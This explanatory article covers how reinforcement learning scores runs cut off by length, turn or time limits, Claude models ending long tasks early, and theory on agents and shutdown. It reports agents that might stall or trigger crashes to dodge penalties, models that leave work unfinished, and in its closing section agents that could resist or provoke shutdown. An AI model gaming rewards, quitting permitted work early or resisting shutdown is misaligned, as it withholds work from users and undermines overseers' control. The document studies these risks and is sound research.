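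Average length does not show where in an answer the model should have stopped. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reach the correct answer, continue reasoning and end up with a wrong one. GRPO penalizes the whole attempt, including the part that found the solution. The paper's method, DASH, looks for intermediate answers in the text and checks each against the known solution. It rewards stretches of reasoning that lead to a correct answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one. It gives less credit each time the model reconfirms a correct answer, to discourage repeated checking.

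They compared the methods on four sets of difficult mathematics problems, starting from a model that averaged 55.7%:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 56.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1 |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5 |

The improvements are small and uneven. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.2% to 65.3% but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%. The bonus for short answers reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 to 58.5%, below the 60.5% the model scored before training. This bonus rewarded cutting useful corrections as well as wasteful repetition. DASH aims to keep the corrections. In its correct answers, the GRPO model trained with DASH ran into a contradiction and resolved it about twice as often as the model trained with GRPO alone.

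### When short answers are the aim

A designer who wants cheap, fast answers may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy. The averaging in GRPO serves no such purpose, because it favors longer wrong answers, which nobody wants. A penalty that makes the model give up on hard questions saves tokens, but the designer probably didn't intend the resulting loss of accuracy. The designer can check whether a penalty reflects a real preference by calculating how much accuracy is lost for each thousand tokens saved, and on which questions.

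Designers can also state the preference more directly. Yang and colleagues describe LCPO, which puts a token budget in the prompt and trains the model to respect it. This is similar to showing a robot the remaining time when the deadline is real. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed limit, then lowers the limit in successive rounds.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gave truncated answers zero reward on purpose. The researchers wanted to shorten the answers of an existing reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, so punishing answers that exceeded a limit of about 4,000 tokens served their goal. The DAPO researchers had treated a similar punishment as noise, because they wanted the most accurate model and had limited length mainly out of practical necessity.

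It still caused problems in training. At first, nearly half the questions gave no information because all 16 answers to each one got zero reward, mostly for exceeding the limit. Later, the model answered about 40% of the questions correctly every time, usually with very short answers. Without a correction, its answers settled at an average of about 2,000 tokens, half of what the designers allowed, although the reward was the same for a correct answer of 2,000 tokens as for one of 4,000.

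The researchers then left out questions whose 16 answers all had the same reward, as DAPO does. They also calculated the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions instead of within each group, and gave the model more freedom to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. With these changes, answers shortened quickly and then grew again to use the available budget. The final model's answers were over 70% shorter than the original model's, with no loss of accuracy.

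## Coding agents that run out of turns, time or context

A *coding agent* is a language model that can run commands on a computer. When it reaches a limit, the files it has edited may already contain a correct solution, whereas a reasoning model that reaches its length limit usually leaves no answer to grade. In training, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. It reads and edits files, runs tests, and sees the output of each command before choosing the next. When it considers the work done, it calls a command usually named `submit`. A program then runs the project's tests on the *patch*, the full set of the agent's edits, and typically gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

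The agent can terminate an episode by calling `submit`. The episode can also end because it reaches a limit on turns (a turn is one command and its output), time, or context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The training program can then score the run as a failure, mask it, or grade the patch as it stands. Teams that have compared these options report conflicting results.

### Masking every run that hits a limit

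Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The agent practised on 4,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each, for six days on 64 processors. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects.

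The training method, a modified GRPO, extended DAPO's masking of overlong answers to every run that filled the context, used up its steps or took more than 20 minutes to generate. Together AI calls this *compact filtering*. In a comparison using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, masking prevented or delayed reward collapse during training.

The explanation is that a patch can pass by luck. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps without noticing, then edit unrelated files until it runs out of steps. If the patch still passes the tests and earns the full reward, training reinforces those edits along with the fix. With masking, the agent earns a reward only for work it chose to submit, which gives it a reason to test the patch first.

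That is a good argument against giving the full reward for an unsubmitted patch, but a score of 0 would also withhold the reward. The case for masking rather than scoring 0 still depends on DAPO's argument that a penalty can fall on sound work.

Together AI reports a second benefit. During training with the mask, the agent wrote less per step and took more steps, which the team interprets as a shift from overthinking within a step to reasoning longer across steps.

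### The same mask, with the opposite result

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, tried this masking on their own agent. The average reward fell steadily and training eventually collapsed.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on about 60,000 examples from successful runs by stronger models, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6% to 57.8%. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using four attempts per task and limits of 150 turns, 90 minutes and 108,000 tokens.

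Early in this stage, about 20% of runs hit a limit. The agent often kept writing and changing its own tests without submitting. When the researchers graded the patches from these runs, 24.3% solved the problem. They attribute the failure to submit to a lack of confidence, which led to repeated checking, and to self-written tests that were stricter than the task required.

They therefore submit the patch automatically at the cutoff and halve its reward. A correct patch earns 1 if the agent submits it and 0.5 if it is submitted automatically, while an incorrect one earns 0 either way. With this rule, the reward grew steadily, and the agent took more turns as training went on. The final agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

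Song and colleagues attribute the conflict with DeepSWE to differences in the starting model and the tasks. DeepSWE started from a model without fine-tuning and was trained on easier problems, while their agent had already learned long procedures from a more varied collection. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by applying the mask to a model without fine-tuning or by restricting their agent to the easier tasks.

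They also tell the agent after every turn how many turns remain. Training and the final test both had a limit of 150 turns, so giving the agent this countdown follows the advice for robots with a real deadline. After reinforcement learning, the agent's test runs clustered between 120 and 140 turns, whereas the fine-tuned model had tended to submit earlier. An agent that uses the countdown to submit just in time would produce this pattern, although some deployed models finish early when their budget runs low.

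### Eight attempts at one task

A worked example shows what each rule teaches. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Two runs submit a patch that passes, three submit one that fails, and three time out. One of the three timed-out patches would pass, which is close to the rate that Song and colleagues found. The table gives each run's reward minus the group's average:

| Treatment of timeouts | Submitted, passes | Submitted, fails | Timed out |
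|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Masked, but counted as 0 in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | no update |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.60 | −0.40 | no update |
| Graded, full reward | +0.63 | −0.38 | +0.63 if it passes, −0.38 if not |
| Graded, half reward | +0.69 | −0.31 | +0.19 if it passes, −0.31 if not |

DeepSWE and SWE-Master compare each run with the average of the *other* runs. This multiplies every figure in a row by the same constant (8/7 for a group of eight), so the signs don't change.

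In the two masked rows, training penalizes a failed submission but not a timeout. If an agent submits a patch that has probability q of passing, its expected advantage is q minus the group's average. If it lets the time run out, training excludes the run, so the advantage is effectively zero. An agent that is unsure of its patch may therefore gain by stalling, because submitting is the worse choice whenever q is below the average, which is 25% in one masked row and 40% in the other.

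This conclusion is derived from the formula, not from observed behavior. The incentive is harmless when the agent can still improve its patch, because its best course is then to keep working until the patch is good enough and submit it. Together AI hoped to encourage this kind of careful testing. Stalling helps the agent only when it has no way to raise its chances above the average.

With the version of masking that leaves timeouts out of the average, the incentive to stall grows as the agent stalls more. Suppose the agent learns to stall in two of the three runs that used to fail, so the group now has two passes, one failure and five timeouts. The average rises to 67%, and the agent needs a 67% chance of success before submitting is worthwhile. With the version that counts timeouts as 0, the average is still 25%.

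A short calculation shows why. Let s be the share of runs that the agent submits and p the share of those that pass. With large groups and timeouts left out of the average, a small change in behaviour gains

Δ(sp) − pΔs = sΔp

Training then favours a higher pass rate among submitted runs, even if the agent submits very few. An agent that submitted a patch in only one run out of ten would have a 100% pass rate if all those patches were correct.

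When timeouts score 0, submitting is never worse than timing out, so the agent should submit even a patch it expects to fail. If the patch left at a timeout is graded for full reward, it earns the same whether or not the agent submits it. If it is graded for half the reward, running to the limit is worthwhile only if the extra work at least doubles the patch's chance of passing.

When a run that times out with a correct patch gets half the reward, training can make that solution less likely on easy tasks. Suppose six runs submit a passing patch, one fails, and one times out with a correct patch. The average reward is 0.81, so the timed-out run has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31.

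Grading at the cutoff resembles the bootstrapping used for walking robots, because both assign a value to an unfinished episode. But the test result gives only the reward the patch would get if the agent stopped there. A run halfway through a sound repair gets 0, even though it might have succeeded with another twenty turns.

### Does masking lead to stalling?

The closest thing to a test comes from Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to repair bugs in two scientific simulators, one of plasma and one of ocean chemistry. Each task had eight attempts, with limits of 50 turns and about 65,000 tokens. They masked runs that hit either limit but kept their rewards in the group's average. The table compares a run of training with this mask and one without it:

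| | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.34, rising to 0.57, then falling to 0.08 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| Share of runs cut off | 29% to 39% | 28.9% to 2.3% |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 to 1,165 |
| Turns per run | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |

Without the mask, a cut-off run normally counted as a failure. The update weighted every token equally, so the longest runs received most of the punishment. The agent learned to write shorter turns, but then it needed more of them, hit the 50-turn limit and was punished again. The researchers describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle.

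With the mask, the share of runs cut off fell almost to zero, so the incentive to stall clearly did not dominate. But the conditions were favourable, because the instructions named the file, line and type of edit behind each bug, and the agent soon solved most tasks. An agent that usually succeeds has little to gain from withholding its patches. On the ocean simulator, where finished attempts averaged only 0.75 at the end of training, the share of runs cut off fell less, from 34% to 24%.

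Geng and colleagues kept masked runs in the average, which is the safer version according to the calculation above. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and the two training runs in the table started from different average rewards.

They also did not examine whether agents near the limit were holding back doubtful patches. One could measure this by grading every patch at the cutoff throughout training, without using the grade as a reward. If masking encourages stalling, the agent should submit a shrinking share of its weak patches. Song and colleagues graded unsubmitted patches this way but give only a single figure, which shows that agents can withhold correct work but not that masking taught them to.

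In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius found that their longest runs often came from an agent repeating the same actions in a loop. They warn that discarding those runs can make loops more frequent, because it removes the examples that would teach the agent to avoid them. They give no measurements of the effect.

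The three comparisons conflict less than they seem to, because each team compared masking with a different rule. Together AI apparently gave the full reward to unsubmitted patches that passed, Geng and colleagues gave cut-off runs nothing, and Song and colleagues gave correct patches half the reward. The results could mean that half the reward works better than masking, and that masking works better than giving either the full reward or none. They fit Song's explanation equally well, because the two teams that benefited from masking had skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations. Choosing between these explanations would require testing all four rules on the same model and tasks.

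The comparison also weakens Together AI's claim of a second benefit. In the unmasked ScienceIDE run, the agent wrote less per turn and took more turns while its reward collapsed. The same pattern appeared during successful training in DeepSWE, so the pattern alone is not a sign of better reasoning.

### What other training recipes do

Masking is still used at large scale. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, part of the published training recipe for Nemotron 3 Super, enables the filter for overlong runs. The agent makes 32 attempts at each task and can use up to 200 turns, an hour and 196,608 tokens. NVIDIA does not say whether the filter also covers runs that exhaust their turns or time.

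Golubev and colleagues penalise long runs instead. They use DAPO's gradual penalty but count turns rather than tokens, so a run that reaches the maximum number of turns loses 1 from its reward. Their agent, based on a 72-billion-parameter model, rose from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified.

In the eight-run example, this penalty changes the advantage of a failed submission from negative to positive. If the three timeouts score −1 and the other runs end before the penalty begins, the average score is −0.125. The advantage is then +1.13 for a passing submission, +0.13 for a failed one and −0.88 for a timeout. Training would reinforce submitting a bad patch because it scores higher than running out of turns.

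Golubev and colleagues point out that even the plain reward of 1 or 0 encourages an agent to submit "at any cost", since admitting failure earns no more than a wrong patch. In real use, a wrong patch wastes a programmer's time. They suggest training the agent to state how confident it is, so that it can decide when to stop without proposing a fix. Masking already lets the agent abstain, in a sense, but only by using up the rest of its budget.

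*Arctic-SWE* (2026) also uses a score of −1, but only when the model's response in a single turn breaks off midway or contains a malformed command. The reasoning is that such a run doesn't show whether the agent could have fixed the bug. A score of 0 would penalize garbled output no more than a genuine failed attempt. The rule also keeps the program from recording a broken-off run as a short success.

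*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades the patch at the cutoff, as SWE-Master does, but gives 80% of the reward instead of half. Running to the limit is then worthwhile if it makes success at least 25% more likely. This rule applies to coding and terminal tasks. In office tasks, such as email and calendar management, a run that exceeds its budget gets 0, because those tasks rarely need long interactions and an overrun often means the agent is repeating commands or issuing invalid ones. With this method, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 70.2% to 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The method also changed the selection and mix of training tasks, so the gain is not evidence for the 80% rule in particular.

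A compromise is to mask only some of the truncated runs. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested this on models that write a program in a single answer. It masked a truncated answer only if it was not known to be wrong and contained no repetitive text. Masking every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then decline. Selective masking was more stable and reached a higher final performance, while still penalising the repetitive text that worried the Nebius team. An agent's loops are harder to recognise than repeated text, since running the same test after every edit can be sensible.

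### Dropping long runs drops hard tasks

Masking also changes which tasks the agent learns from. Success rates fell as runs got longer on all four of Song and colleagues' task collections, partly because harder problems need more turns. A rule that drops long runs therefore drops more runs on hard problems than on easy ones.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and 10% of runs on easy tasks and 60% on hard tasks hit the limit. Masking those runs reduces the hard tasks' share of the runs from half to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. The loss of useful signal can be even greater. If only two of eight attempts at a hard task finish and both fail, their rewards are equal, and with the other six left out of the average, the agent learns nothing from that task.

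*What Broke & Why* reports an extreme case in which many sound runs hit the length limit, so masking discarded most of each batch. The remaining attempts at a task were often too few to differ in reward, and the average reward stopped improving. No error message revealed the cause. Raising the limit solved the problem.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze gives a general argument against masking. Long attempts aren't filtered out when people use the finished model, so training only on the rest prepares it for a different situation. Masking also gives the agent no incentive to avoid whatever is masked. As a possible example, kalomaze cites Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that masked overlong answers and saw rewards rise while test results worsened. The project attributed the problem to small batches, while kalomaze suspects the mask but acknowledges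 that too many other factors were involved to prove it.

Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that long runs are valuable. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared two training sets of about 145 million tokens each, one containing only runs of at least five turns and the other a random sample. The model trained on the longer runs scored 3.5 percentage points higher on average, even though it had about a third fewer runs to train on. However, five turns is short for a coding agent, so this result is weak evidence about runs near a limit of 150 turns.

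In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), about 35% of runs exceeded the limit of 32,768 tokens. A model fine-tuned only on runs that fit within the limit did better than one also trained on truncated versions of the long runs. A truncated demonstration doesn't show how the work ends, so leaving it out can be better than including it. The experiment did not test training on the long runs in full, so the model might still have learned something from them.

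Long runs can drop out of the training data for reasons unrelated to the reward. Zhang and colleagues generate runs on one set of processors while another set updates the model. Whenever they send the updated model across, they discard every unfinished run. This saves computing time but introduces a bias towards tasks the agent finishes quickly, because a long run is more likely to be in progress at that moment. Once 80% of the runs in a group are complete, they also stop any remaining run when it reaches 40 minutes.

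Raising the limits during training reduces the problem but takes more computing time. Golubev and colleagues trained first with a context of about 65,000 tokens, then doubled both the context and the number of turns. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, and the agent submitted more of its runs. Scores on a second set of newer problems hardly changed. The researchers also adjusted task difficulty and several other settings, so the longer limits may not explain all of the improvement.

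### Crashes and other endings the agent did not choose

The case for masking is strongest when the agent did not cause the run to end. Song and colleagues mask a run if its *container*, the isolated copy of the project in which the agent works, fails to start. Zhang and colleagues also leave such failures out of the group's average. Otherwise a broken server would lower the average and make the other attempts look better than they were.

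Agents cause some crashes themselves, though. NVIDIA runs agents in containers that share memory with the host machine, so its recipe includes a monitor that stops runaway processes. It also blocks commands such as `killall`, which could shut down the training programs on the same machine. If a team masks every crash, an agent with a doubtful patch could avoid a penalty by causing a crash. Either the agent or the machine can cause a timeout too, because even an efficient agent can run out of time on a slow machine.

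Test software may also record a pass when a program exits early without reporting an error.

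## Language models that wrap up early near a context limit

A coding agent can fail a task by acting as though it is about to reach its context limit when it still has plenty of room to work. Engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this in September 2025 while rebuilding Devin around Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model hurried to finish and sometimes stopped early. This pattern became known as *context anxiety*, though the name describes only how the model acts and does not imply that it feels anything.

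### How a model can tell how much room is left

A language model's *context window* is all the text it can refer to while it writes, including what it is writing. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to working memory. As an agent works, its window fills with instructions, commands, their output and the model's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5's window normally holds 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages of text by Anthropic's estimate. If the window fills partway through a response, the response is cut off.

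The text doesn't mark where the context window ends. A model can estimate this from how much has already been written, or the software can provide the count. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's servers give the total at the start and an update after each command, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. No other Claude model receives these messages automatically. The count is a *horizon signal*, which is any information about how much time or room an agent has left, like the clock shown to the Hopper that dived at the end of its run.

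Anthropic expected the count to keep the model working. When it released Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that tracking tokens "helps prevent premature task abandonment".

### What Cognition saw in Devin

*Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 improved Devin's planning performance by 18% and its results in Cognition's end-to-end tests by 12%. But the model managed its own work differently from earlier models, so Cognition had to redesign the agent to suit it.

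Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that the engineers found the model began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it neared its context limit. This could be useful, but the model also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it had ample room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

The underestimates are surprising because Anthropic's servers give this model an exact count. Perhaps the count did not reach the model in Cognition's tests, or the model relied on its own estimate between updates. It is unclear from Nolan's account which explanation is right.

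Cognition worked around this by turning on a trial version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens, but capping its use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally and stopped taking the shortcuts. Anthropic's servers send the model a token total that matches its available window, so this total was presumably 1 million. After the model had used 180,000 tokens, the remaining count it received would have been 820,000 instead of 20,000.

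The length of the text alone probably did not cause the shortcuts, because the workaround changed the apparent limit while allowing just as much text. Length was a plausible cause because models become less accurate as their context fills up, so an agent might do careless work after 180,000 tokens whatever it knows about the limit. Nolan reports no success rates or number of runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

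The workaround also leads the model to plan for more context than it will get. Without intervention, the run breaks off mid-task at 200,000 tokens, so Devin has to save or shorten the history before then. Cognition's engineers wrote that they now had to consider when the model would summarise by itself and when they needed to step in.

### Summarising the history or starting afresh

Anthropic met the same problem when its engineers tried to have Claude build complete applications without human help. The program that runs an agent, passing on its commands and returning the results, is called a *harness*. When a task is too long for one context window, the harness can continue it in either of two ways:

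- *Compaction* replaces the older part of the history with a summary, and the same agent carries on.
- A *context reset* clears the window completely. A new agent starts from a written handover that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

In an engineering post on these experiments, Anthropic reports that compaction alone was not enough to make Sonnet 4.5 work well on long tasks, and that resets became essential. The company's explanation is that compaction does not give the agent a clean slate, so the tendency to wrap up can persist.

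How Anthropic used resets may also have helped. One agent first divided the project into a list of features, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time and left a handover for the next session. An agent that wrapped up after one feature had done what the harness required, and stopping early does much less damage when another agent is ready to take over.

Resets make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens and add delay, and the new agent knows only what it can learn from the handover and the project files. Compaction can lose information too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know in advance which parts of the history an agent will need later. In October 2025, Anthropic advised developers to consider a fresh window instead of compaction, because Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out the state of a project from its files. The new agent could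 start by reading the progress notes, the test results and the record of past changes.

### Did Opus 4.5 lose the habit or the countdown?

The next model Anthropic tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer needed the resets. According to the engineering post, it "largely removed that behavior on its own", and Anthropic ran the agents through a whole project in one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* states more definitely that the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer useful. Neither post gives a measurement, so the difference between "largely removed" and "gone" may only be wording.

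Anthropic treats this as an improvement in the model and an example of how quickly a harness can go out of date. But according to *Context windows*, Opus 4.5 does not receive the automatic token countdown. Unless the harness supplied one, both the model and the information it received had changed. Opus 4.5 might also have wrapped up early if it had seen the same countdown. Running Opus 4.5 with a countdown and Sonnet 4.5 without one would show which change mattered.

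### Early stopping in the models of 2026

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that this 2026 model still wraps up early in rare cases during very long sessions. The model may suggest a new session, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work, most often when the harness shows a countdown of the remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where they can, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample context left.

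This is the same remedy as hiding the training time limit from a robot that has to keep walking. With compaction, the end of the window is a truncation because the work continues afterward, but a countdown alone makes it look like the task is about to end.

Fable 5 can nevertheless keep working for a long time. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, describes leaving it to work overnight and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours, whereas earlier models had stayed on task for an hour at most. This is one customer's experience in a promotional article, and Alberti does not mention context limits.

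Language models can also stop early for reasons unrelated to the context window. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this later model sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user already requested. The recommended instructions include a line against stopping because the session is long, but much of their effect comes from the opening sentence, which tells the model that the user is not watching. This suggests that the model often stops because it expects a reply rather than because it expects to run out of context.

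As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic in its guide to Claude Haiku 5.5, and finishing long tasks as a topic in its guide to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Neither model automatically receives a token count, so if the early stops do involve context limits, they can happen without that count.

The same page still warns that Claude may try to finish as it approaches the limit, and suggests telling the model that compaction will let it continue indefinitely. The warning is weak evidence about the newest models, because it has barely changed since October 2025 and appears in a passage on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

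### Was stopping early rewarded in training?

Models may wrap up early because of how training scores unfinished runs. Suppose an agent has a patch with a 60% chance of passing the tests. More work would raise this to 80%, but there is a probability r that the run hits a limit first and scores 0. The expected score from continuing is 0.8 × (1 − r), so training favours submitting the patch at once whenever r is above 25%. When people use the finished model in a harness with compaction, the agent can keep working after it reaches the context limit, so r is close to zero and it should continue. A model that kept its habit from training would stop too soon.

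The same reasoning might explain why the model tends to underestimate how much room it has left. Suppose the agent knows only that the limit is between 180,000 and 220,000 tokens, with every value equally likely. If it plans to finish at 200,000, the limit will cut off half its runs, so the 20,000 tokens beyond 180,000 would have to double its chance of success to be worthwhile. Training would therefore favour acting as though the limit were near the lower end of the range. An exact token count removes most of this uncertainty, although the agent still cannot know how much text its next command will return.

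Experiments on other models give this explanation some support. The mathematics answers in DLER at first settled at about half the permitted length, while the coding agent SWE-Master, which could see how many turns it had left, used most of its turns. We would expect both results if agents leave a larger safety margin when they have to guess the limit than when they can see it. But the two projects differed in many other ways, including the reward for runs that were cut off. Anthropic's accounts of context anxiety give no details of how the company scored such runs when it trained Sonnet 4.5.

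### Other possible causes

Another possible cause is training that taught the model to manage a token budget. The timing fits, since Cognition considered Sonnet 4.5 the first model to be aware of its own context window. A model trained this way might ration its tokens too strictly. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, makes the related guess that Anthropic trained the model on the working habits of Claude Code, its coding agent, which summarises long histories and passes information between agents in files. That would explain why the model wrote summaries near the limit, but not why it left tasks unfinished.

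Fable 5's sensitivity to a visible countdown also fits this explanation, but it does not rule out the others. A countdown can trigger a habit however the model learned it. For example, training that penalized runs for hitting the limit could also teach a model to hurry when the countdown is low.

The model may instead be imitating people. Its training text presumably includes exam answers that end in a rush and articles whose writers mention that they are running out of space. A model that reads that little room is left might do the same, even without being rewarded for it. There is no direct evidence for this, and imitation alone does not explain why Sonnet 4.5 behaved so differently from Opus 4.5, since both models learned from large amounts of human writing. Either later training changed the habit in one of them, or Opus 4.5 did not show it because it had no countdown.

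No published training experiment isolates the cause. A direct test would train four copies of the same model, with unfinished runs either scored as failures or masked, and with or without a countdown. Researchers could then test each copy with the same amount of text in its window while varying how much room they tell it is left. If imitation is the cause, all four copies should stop early, and so should the model before any reinforcement learning. If the scoring is the cause, only the copies whose unfinished runs were scored as failures should stop early.

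### When a countdown is useful

When a limit on cost or time is real, an agent that is told about it can leave its work in a usable state. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional countdown for several models released in 2026, including Fable 5. The developer sets a token budget for a whole task, and the countdown shows the model how many tokens remain. The budget is advisory, and a separate limit cuts off a response that becomes too long. The countdown is meant to help the model summarise its findings or report its progress before the tokens run out.

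This works only if the count is right. In a long task, a developer's program sends the whole conversation back to the model with each request, but the budget counts each piece of text only once. In Anthropic's example of a security check, three turns reduce a budget of 100,000 tokens to about 81,000. If the program also subtracts tokens from the budget while resending everything, the countdown falls too quickly and the model finishes earlier than it needs to.

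A token budget that is too small can cause behaviour much like context anxiety. A model given 20,000 tokens for a coding task that needs several hours may refuse to start, greatly reduce the scope of the task or stop with a partial result. This can be sensible when the limit is real, but if the developer chose the number carelessly and would have paid for more, the model has left work undone unnecessarily. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens similar tasks use without a budget, and starting with a budget that would cover 99% of them.

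This is practical advice, and the documentation gives no success rates with and without the countdown. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published alongside Sonnet 4.5, doesn't measure the countdown's effect either, because its experiments changed the contents of the window and not the agent's information about its size. On an internal test of search agents, removing old command results from the window improved performance by 29%, and adding a memory that the agent could write to raised the gain to 39%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web searching, removing old results cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have filled the window.

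SWE-Master's results do not isolate the effect of a countdown either, because its training changed much more than the information the agent received. The simulated walkers provide a cleaner comparison, but those that benefited from a clock had trained from the start with an accurate clock and a deadline that ended the episode. Sonnet 4.5 in Devin had no accurate estimate of how much context it had left, and reaching the limit did not have to end the task because the harness could shorten the history.

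## Agents that avoid, seek or ignore shutdown

A person with an off switch can end an episode at any moment, often because of something the agent did, whereas a context window fills up after a fixed number of tokens. Shutdown can create the same survival and termination biases as other endings, but a capable agent might also be able to influence the person or disable the switch.

### Death as missing probability

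AIXI is a theoretical agent and a mathematical model of general intelligence. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, adjusts those weights as it observes more, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses AIXI to study how a reward-maximising agent would treat its own death.

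At each step, AIXI assigns a probability to each observation it might receive next. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers get stuck and never produce another observation. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. For example, if only two observations are possible, with probabilities of 58% and 40%, there is a 2% chance that the agent observes nothing more. It would then also stop acting, because it chooses each action in response to an observation.

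*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats any shortfall from 1 in the sum of AIXI's predicted probabilities as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The paper proves that each policy has the same value under this definition as it would if death were an absorbing state with zero reward. AIXI therefore values death at exactly zero, although nobody chose that number or described death to it.

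The next two theorems concern a simpler agent that already knows its true environment:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, as in the range from 0 to 1, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs rely on death having a value of zero. When rewards range from 0 to 1, no action can be worth less than that. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value, which makes that action better than death. When rewards are negative, staying alive is always worth less than zero, so death is best. As in the example of the goal and the pit, subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse the best choice unless the subtraction also applies after the episode ends.

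The paper's summary states the second theorem for rewards from −1 to 0, but the proof requires every reward to be negative. If the agent could earn exactly 0 at every step, staying alive would be as good as dying.

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two models that are identical except that one gives no chance of death and the other gives a 10% chance at each step. Only dying would be evidence for the dangerous model, and AIXI can never observe its own death. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous model by 0.9. After 20 steps, AIXI is 89% confident in the safe model, even if the dangerous one is true.

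Martin and colleagues proved that if an agent's models include both the true, risky environment and a safe version of it, the weight the agent gives the risky version relative to the safe one never rises. They also proved that if the true environment is computable and the agent starts with AIXI's preference for simple models, its estimate of its chance of death approaches zero along the path it actually follows, so it becomes more confident that it is safe as it survives more danger.

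That confidence need not extend to actions it never tries. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, an AIXI agent with positive rewards never jumps, so its experience gives it no reason to doubt that the fall would be fatal.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of making itself more intelligent. Such an agent does not resist shutdown under the definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024). Martin and colleagues acknowledge that it could still be dangerous. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues warn that it might misbehave on purpose so that people shut it down, or do serious harm to make sure that nobody could ever turn it back on.

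### Interruptions that distort what an agent learns

An operator may want to stop an agent without changing what it learns about its task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot has more reason to stay indoors, although the designer considers the boxes outside more important.

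Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as though nobody will interrupt it again. When the operator presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a separate policy, such as standing still. The learning algorithm treats this as if the agent had chosen to stop. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, its own policy eventually chooses the actions that would be best if no more interruptions occurred.

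An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives can fail this test. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Moving between two places instead earns 1 per step, which is worth 2 without interruptions. But an operator stops the agent at least half the time when it is in the second of these places, and it earns nothing for that step. Moving is then worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays where nobody interrupts it, whereas a safely interruptible agent would learn to move.

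Whether an agent has this property depends on how it bootstraps. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s, but they use different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

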